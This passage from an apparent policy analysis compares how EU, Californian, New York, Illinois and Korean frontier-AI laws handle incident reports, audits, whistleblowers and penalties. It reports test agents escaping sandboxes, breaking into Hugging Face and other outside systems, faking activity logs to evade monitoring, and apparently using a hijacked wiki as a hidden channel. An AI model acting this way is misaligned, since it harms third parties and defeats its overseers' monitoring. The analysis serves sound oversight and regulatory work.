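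OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

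The filing does not prove that OpenAI accepts the Commission's broad reading of the Act, since a company may report an incident as a precaution and still deny that it had to. However, Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about another episode in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. If the Commission believes that the Act required that report, it has already taken a position against a general exemption for testing.

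### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's first response was informal. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to a wider group of developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients. She said the requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

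On 9 October, the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts, on models escaping control, according to the Commission's page on the panel. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

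Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent requests about the two summer incidents.

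Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, or perhaps in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

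According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The Commission could argue that both companies sell models in the EU, that they had to assess the risks of developing those models, and that a careful assessment would have considered a test model reaching the internet. This may be the Commission's best approach, because it would not have to prove that either company missed a reporting deadline for an unreleased model.

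Timing may also make fines difficult to impose. The duties already applied when the breaches happened, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A company could reasonably contest a fine for conduct that had ended by then. The Commission would find it easier to pursue a company whose risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office already has the powers it needs and mainly lacks resources and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin is less confident. He told Soares that a provider can simply report that it has fixed the problem or shut down the model, and that regulators should specify measures to prevent another incident, such as limits on internet access. Withdrawing a model from the market would achieve little if the company had never released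 it.

### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for unreleased models. A model counts as a frontier model based on the computation used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it. The difficulty is in how the law defines an incident.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident. No theft of the models' weights led to an injury. The harm was far below the thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of the models, but this caused no death or injury.

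The fourth kind, deceiving the developer, is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test therefore seems too broad. Agents that fake their activity logs are arguably using deceptive techniques to get around the developer's monitoring.

The Attorney General would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company while concealing their activity arguably did. OpenAI could reply that the agents were seeking the answers to a test and had no means to cause harm on the scale the law requires. Snow also gave his view before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. The office's conclusion is therefore plausible, but less obvious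 than it first appeared.

The Claude incidents fit the fourth kind less well, since Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to escape or pursue goals of their own. The wiki fits better, because agents that communicate through an outside website may be avoiding their developer's monitoring. But it would be difficult to link 18,000 posts on a disused site to a catastrophe.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". New York's and Illinois's laws would probably not have changed this even if they had been in force, because a 72-hour reporting deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. In South Korea, the government has not publicly recognised any model as covered, so the question of whether its law covered these events would not have arisen.

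### What the duty on internal use covers

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, as O'Melveny notes.

These provisions fit the OpenAI breach fairly well if testing a model counts as using it. SB 53 does not define internal use. A narrow reading would cover only putting a model to work, such as having it write the company's software, while a broad reading would cover everything staff do with the model. The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, since a model that escapes during a test is as dangerous as one that escapes while writing code.

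But a summary of risk assessments is a poor substitute for an incident report. Suppose a company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. If a model escapes on 5 July, the state may not hear about it until the end of September. Even then, the company might report only that it has reassessed the risk of escape and strengthened its controls, without mentioning that an escape took place.

The framework may give the Attorney General a better basis for enforcement, because a company that promised to contain its test models but failed to may have broken its own rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, according to Mission Local. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

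### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

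Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but did not think the work was finished. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill defined a safety incident partly as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's original RAISE Act used almost the same words. Both states therefore considered a definition that did not depend on actual harm before adopting a narrower one.

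Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have made a report more likely. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach increased the risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 also defined as harm on a very large scale. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI's proposal would have covered its own most public failure, but not all of them:

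| Event | EU Code, if the AI Act applies | SB 53 as it stands | SB 53 with OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | No, according to the state, though the deception category is arguable | Yes |
| The three Claude incidents | Probably, as cybersecurity breaches | No | Yes |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Unclear, since no category fits well | Probably not | Probably not |
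| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Probably not, unless it already involved an outside system | Probably not | Perhaps, since the agents' conduct "could" have led to a breach |

The wiki case best shows the limits of OpenAI's definition, which depends on a third party's confidential information. The wiki's owner apparently had none at stake. Yet agents that set up a hidden communication channel may be a better warning of future trouble than agents that steal a few passwords. A definition that also included evading the developer's monitoring would cover both kinds of incident, especially if lawmakers removed the requirement to show increased catastrophic risk.

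### How much should reach the regulator?

Most of the evidence that could help prevent an accident comes from near misses. The alert of 27 June is an example. OpenAI's staff saw agents behaving strangely, judged that the test could continue, and learned within weeks that agents had broken into another company. A regulator that had received similar alerts from several developers might have noticed that models were getting out of test environments. If a regulator hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses, it will usually learn of the problem too late to prevent them.

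Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie want California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, but they also list how to sort that information among the main decisions the state has to make. The Office of Emergency Services said in a statement to Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 test runs involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. If a law required a report whenever an automatic monitor flagged a run, and the monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, Anthropic would send about 141 false alarms along with the six real cases. Ten companies of the same size would send about 1,400 false alarms. If each took an official one working day to check, they would occupy more than six people for a year, and the real cases might wait in the same queue.

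A broad reporting duty could also lead companies to search for incidents less often, because each search could produce many urgent legal filings. The EU's and California's deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident, so a company that reads few of its test logs will have little to report. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them, months after the first one. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Lawmakers could counter the incentive to search less by requiring developers to monitor their tests, as OpenAI proposes, and not only report what they find.

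Aviation deals with the same problem by separating the two kinds of report. Airlines must quickly notify investigators of accidents, while American pilots can send confidential accounts of near misses to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate them. The programme receives around 100,000 reports a year, and its staff look for patterns rather than investigate each case.

Something similar could work for AI. A developer would have a few days to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt and the model had not been released. It would record lesser events, such as a blocked escape or a tampered log, in a standard format and send them with the quarterly summaries that California already requires. A small agency could read ten such files every three months. This would not help when a company fails to notice an incident, but it would have covered all the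 events of the summer. Someone outside OpenAI would have received its June alert, although perhaps not in time to protect Hugging Face.

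## Outside audits and protection for whistleblowers

Companies write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, so a regulator has to decide whether to believe them. Outside auditors can compare a company's claims with its records and its models, and employees can reveal what the records leave out. Of the five regimes, only Illinois requires an audit of whether a company follows its framework, and only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outsiders to test the models. California has the most detailed whistleblower rules, but they don't cover contractors.

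### What an audit can check

People use the word "audit" for three checks. The biology company whose high tier starts at a 30% success rate in its volunteer trial could undergo all of them. In a model evaluation, outsiders test the model themselves, for example by repeating the trial with their own volunteers. In a compliance audit, they check the company's records to see whether it ran the trial before release and added the safeguards it had promised. In an adequacy review, they judge whether the framework is good enough, including whether 30% is too high.

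The competitor with the 50% tier would pass a compliance audit if it followed its framework, but might well fail an adequacy review.

| Regime | Model evaluation by outsiders | Compliance audit by outsiders | Independent adequacy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No, though the AI Office can question the framework |
| California and New York | No, but the company must describe any | No | No |
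| Illinois | No, but the company must describe any | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| South Korea (Article 32) | No | No | No |

### The Illinois audit

The AI safety Act enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The audit covers only the section of the Act with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The auditor does not have to check the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit a little too broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations.

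Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether it pays and how much may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

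The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material.

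In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists and explains material deviations, and recommends how the developer could comply better. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules, and discloses the audit's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

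Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and security details. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

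The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, so an auditor hired on 1 January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The public may not see a first report until 2029.

An audit would have helped only partly in the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal evidence on whether the model could work independently for long periods. But the two sides mainly disagreed about what the framework meant, and the Illinois Act gives auditors no special authority to settle that question.

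### Audits that California and New York dropped

Illinois revived the idea of independent audits, which both of the other states had considered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of the records it required. An earlier version of SB 53 called for independent audits from 2030, two years later than in Illinois. The committee lists removing these audits among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

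New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the Attorney General, according to MultiState. This requirement was also dropped, although the expert group Newsom appointed had called independent risk assessment essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare.

Both laws now require large developers only to describe any outside assessment in their frameworks and transparency reports. The texts from AGORA and the New York State Senate set no minimum, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it used none.

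Illinois has also tried to stop a weaker federal law from replacing its audits. All three states let developers meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal regime. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires such a regime to include independent audits.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's Code requires model evaluations rather than compliance audits. For each systemic risk, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

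There are two exceptions, one of which is the exemption for similarly safe models. The other applies if the company started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for failed searches is understandable, since there may be no qualified people to hire, but it makes the duty weakest for the risks on which expertise is scarcest. A company could also attract no applicants because it offered poor terms, so the AI Office should consider the terms offered as well as how long the call stayed open.

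The Code also requires a company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement does not apply if the model falls under the exception for similarly safe models.

### Too few evaluators and too little time

A rough calculation shows how much work the Code could create. Suppose six companies each release three models a year that need outside evaluation for four risks. If each evaluation takes four people the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate, the total is

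6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 5,760 working days

or about 26 people working full-time. That sounds manageable, but some of these people must know both practical virology and how to test a model, and the developers want to hire them too. Companies also tend to release models at similar times, so a group large enough for an average month would be too small for a busy one.

Evaluators often get much less than 20 days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received early versions of the model less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have needed substantial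 further experiments to learn much.

### No agreed standard to audit against

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

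Auditing an AI developer is only partly like auditing a company's accounts. Illinois's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where such standards govern how auditors gather evidence and separate accounting rules determine what the accounts must contain. AI has no equivalent of those accounting rules, because each developer writes its own framework. A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm a cash balance, but nobody outside an AI developer has a reliable figure for how dangerous its model is.

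In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect compliance audits to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure outsiders, but also to add costs and security risks. How much an auditor can verify depends largely on how precise the framework is. An auditor can check a promise to run a trial with 100 volunteers before release, but can hardly check a promise to test "thoroughly". Published frameworks have scored poorly, so the first auditors may often have little to check.

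### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and can replace that auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. The Act does not require developers to change auditors regularly, and it creates no body to license or inspect auditors.

The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's products, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give about 470,000 staff access to Claude. If such deals count, some of the largest audit firms cannot audit the developers they work with; otherwise, a firm could certify a company whose products it sells. It seems better to count resale deals as a financial interest, but also excluding every firm that is a developer's customer might leave almost no one eligible to audit.

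Non-profit evaluators avoid part of this problem. METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it still depends on them for access. People also move between evaluators, companies and regulators. Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Another author of the Carnegie study of SB 53 has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, according to the affiliations that Ziosi and her co-authors list. An adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

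### Secrecy and legal risk

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access, since thieves want model weights and an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. But evaluators often need more than the public product, such as a version without safeguards or the model's unedited reasoning. They can get this without a copy of the weights by working on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

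Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers who know about such limits can take them into account, as they could with the Hugging Face investigation. The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but not the information a company refused to provide.

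A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards without an agreement could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who get access after release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. Signatories also normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The US state laws have no similar provision.

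An Illinois auditor may also worry about signing the certificate, because injured people or investors might quote it in a lawsuit if a disaster follows. The Act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves other law in place.

### Who can report a problem

Auditors mostly see what a company has written down. If a manager cancels a test verbally, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. But speaking up can cost employees money. San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in 2024 about an agreement not to criticise the company. Staff who refused to sign it "would lose all the equity" they held.

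| Regime | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by national law, including protection from retaliation |
| California | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, court orders and lawyers' fees |
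| New York | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, under general labour law | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific public danger | A supervisor or public body | Lawsuit and damages |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, but for the Illinois Act | As in California, plus the emergency management agency | None in the Act itself; general whistleblower law still applies |
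| South Korea | Anyone, under general law, if that law lists the AI Basic Act | Breaches of listed laws | Designated authorities and others | Set by general law |

In California, a covered employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up.

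Large developers in California must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee each month how the investigation is going, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that of seven developers, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

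Illinois copied California's internal reporting channel but not its rules for lawsuits. The Illinois AI law does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and it creates no private right to sue. A dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law preserves.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. MultiState reports that lawmakers removed it in an earlier amendment. Workers there rely on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines "employee" to include former employees and individual contractors who have no employees. The law firm Davis+Gilbert says this wider definition took effect in January 2022, along with changes that made it easier to bring claims and obtain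 damages.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, although the AI Office had opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. Signatories of the Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. That promise may matter most to staff in California, because the directive probably does not protect someone who works there under an American contract.

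### A contractor reports a skipped evaluation

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to run a biology test before every release. A self-employed virologist hired to help with testing learns that the company released a model without the test. She tells the authorities, and the company ends her contract.

In California, the contractor would probably have no protection under SB 53, which covers only employees. Her position would be much better if she could show that the company had misclassified her. A staff member in the same job would be protected, because a company that skips a promised test violates its own framework and therefore SB 53, and would not have to show that anyone had been hurt. A programmer on another team could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves for employees outside its own definition.

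The virologist would have more protection if she worked in New York. Section 740 covers individual contractors like her, and from January 2027 skipping the test would breach the RAISE Act. In Illinois, the AI law would again not cover her because she is not an employee. Even an employee could have difficulty qualifying for protection there in 2027, because companies do not have to follow a framework until 2028. The employee would have to point to a substantial danger or to another breach, such as a false public statement that the company had run the test.

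If she worked in the EU, the directive would cover her as a self-employed person. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and showed a breach of the AI Act, which requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models. In South Korea, the general law could protect her even if she were not an employee, but only if it covered the AI Basic Act.

### The late changes to SB 53

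California's bill dropped whistleblower protection for contractors shortly before it passed. San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced a definition of who was protected that had included employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. It adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

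Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition a threat to transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected to the limits on what people may report and said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that protecting too many people could encourage unfair use of the law and expose trade secrets. Senator Wiener said he believed the law protected reports made before or after harm. Business groups had wanted to drop the special rules altogether. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records their argument that existing law protected people who reported illegal conduct, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective.

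Wiener is right about the timing, because employees who qualify for protection under SB 53 can report a substantial danger before the risk materialises. They can also report any breach of the law, and in either case need only "reasonable cause" to believe it. San Francisco Public Press writes that employees mostly get protection only after an injury or death, but this confuses what employees can report with which employees qualify. The definition of a critical safety incident, which often requires actual harm, helps determine who qualifies. Protecting reports of lawful but dangerous conduct is also more useful in AI than in most industries, because SB 53 forbids so little.

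The criticism of who qualifies for protection is much stronger. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with providing a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights. These provisions do not help the virologist, because the law does not cover her. Concern about trade secrets does not justify excluding her, since SB 53 protects reports to officials and responsible colleagues, not newspapers, and exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests. California could close most of the gap by adopting New York's definition of an employee for these rules.

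## Regulators' powers, penalties and staff

Audit findings and employee tips have little effect unless someone can act on them. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, take it off the market and fine its provider. The US states are mostly limited to suing for penalties, and South Korea's science ministry can issue orders backed by a small fine. As of early December 2026, no regulator in the five jurisdictions had announced a fine for breaking these duties.

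### A case in the European Union

The hypothetical developer set its "high" biology tier at a 50% success rate and released its model without a filter. The AI Office might suspect that this tier is too lenient.

The Office would probably start with a "technical compliance dialogue." Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers these dialogues as a first tool and may turn to its formal powers if one does not resolve its concerns. The developer might agree to lower the tier.

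If the company refuses, the Commission can request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, such as the raw results of the volunteer trial and the minutes of the meeting that chose 50%. Mätzler notes that the first such letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request without being fined, but it must not answer falsely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that ignores it. The text on fines does not distinguish between first and second requests, so a company that ignores the first one risks a fine.

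Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can test a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts. According to Lawfare, the usual triggers for testing are insufficient information from the company or an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work. This is sensible, because a company that could read the evaluators' biology questions could train the model to refuse exactly those.

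When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators work with the large developers, so a strict reading of this rule would leave few to choose from.

Suppose the experts repeat the trial with better tools and 35% of the volunteers succeed. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to add a filter, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

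Article 93 oddly sets an explicit evidential test for requesting a filter but none for requesting a recall, beyond the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still almost certainly expect stronger reasons for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101, which covers fines, mentions interim measures. The first provider to have a launch blocked will probably argue, with some justification, that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the AI Act does not contain.

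Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can then see the file, although normally only its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents. The Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Our developer would say that it had followed its own framework in good faith, and the Commission might answer that ignoring competitors' 30% tiers was negligent.

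The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. A challenge does not normally suspend a decision, so a withdrawn model would stay off the market unless the Court ordered otherwise. The Court has more power over fines than over other decisions, and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

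### The American and Korean authorities

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but the law does not let it fine anyone or inspect a model. The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties if, for example, a large developer fails to publish its framework or report an incident. The Attorney General can also use general investigative powers, including subpoenas, to obtain a company's records. Steptoe notes that private parties cannot sue under the law, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

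New York has a similar division between its Attorney General and the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois has one between its Attorney General and its emergency management agency.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. A company that does poor safety work under Article 32 of the statute risks a fine only if it ignores the ministry's order.

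| Authority | Information | Access to the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Formal requests, with fines for false answers | Yes, down to the weights | Yes, through interim measures, restriction or withdrawal |
| California | Reports from companies; subpoenas | No express power | None in SB 53 |
| New York (from 2027) | Reports, plus whatever the new office's rules require | No express power | None in the RAISE Act since the 2026 rewrite |
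| Illinois (in phases from 2027) | Reports and redacted audits | No express power | None in the Illinois Act |
| South Korea | Reports and investigations | Possible in an investigation | Perhaps, by ordering a company to stop a violation |

An American state might still be able to stop some releases indirectly. Under general state law, attorneys general can ask courts to stop unlawful business practices. If a company's framework promised an outside test before release, California could ask a judge to block the release until the test was done. The company would reply that SB 53 provides only for financial penalties. Even if the state won, it could enforce only what the company had promised.

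### How large the penalties are

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the ceiling for a fine is

the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The 3% ceiling exceeds €15 million only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For one with €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies, which is 15% of its turnover. Lawfare puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

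The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks a safety duty, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or ignores a requested measure. The official text does not contain the lower maximum of 1% that Lawfare gives for withholding information or access. A lower fine for hiding a bad test result than for the underlying breach would give companies a reason to hide the result.

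These are maximum figures. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature originally passed. Illinois also provides for civil penalties. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won. The next table applies these limits to a company with annual revenue of 20 billion, treating euros and dollars as equal.

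| Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU: €600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| California, one violation: $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea: 30 million won (about $22,500) | 0.0001% | 35 seconds |

A company could commit several violations in California. If it skipped a promised test before releasing three versions of a model, the Attorney General might count three violations, while the company might count only one. But even 50 violations would cost this company at most $50 million, or 0.25% of its revenue.

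### What they can deter

If a promised test would delay a release by a month and cost the company 50 million in lost sales, a California penalty of $1 million would not make the test worthwhile, even if the company were certain to be caught. The company's maximum EU fine of 600 million would make it worthwhile if the company thought its chance of paying the fine was above about 8% (50 ÷ 600).

In practice, the company would expect a fine below the maximum. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but the Commission's first fine under it, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million. If the company expected a €120 million fine, the test would be cheaper only if the chance of paying the fine exceeded 42%.

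Losing access to the European market could cost the company much more than a fine. If a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU, a complete withdrawal would cost it about €77 million a week in revenue, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine within eight weeks. The Commission's threat to cut off access is less credible once hospitals, banks and software firms have built products on the model, because doing so would hurt them too. The threat is most credible shortly before a launch, when few customers depend on the new model, so the disputed power to order interim measures is more valuable than it looks.

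Under the American laws, fear of a damaged reputation probably deters companies more than the penalty does. A court ruling that a company had lied about its safety tests could make government agencies and banks reluctant to deal with it. Injured people and investors could also cite the ruling in lawsuits over far larger sums. A company that expects these consequences may take a violation seriously even if the penalty is $1 million. But they will deter companies only if the state investigates and publishes its findings.

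Korea's fine is too small to influence a frontier developer by itself, and the ministry has postponed it. According to the International Trade Administration, the grace period covers at least 2026, so ordinary fines could begin in 2027 at the earliest. Until the period ends, the ministry also generally defers investigations, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Postponing fines gives companies time to adapt to a new law, but the delay in investigations is harder to defend because the ministry could have used the year to learn which models meet its three conditions without punishing anyone.

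### Staff and expertise

The Commission's ability to use its powers depends on its staff. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

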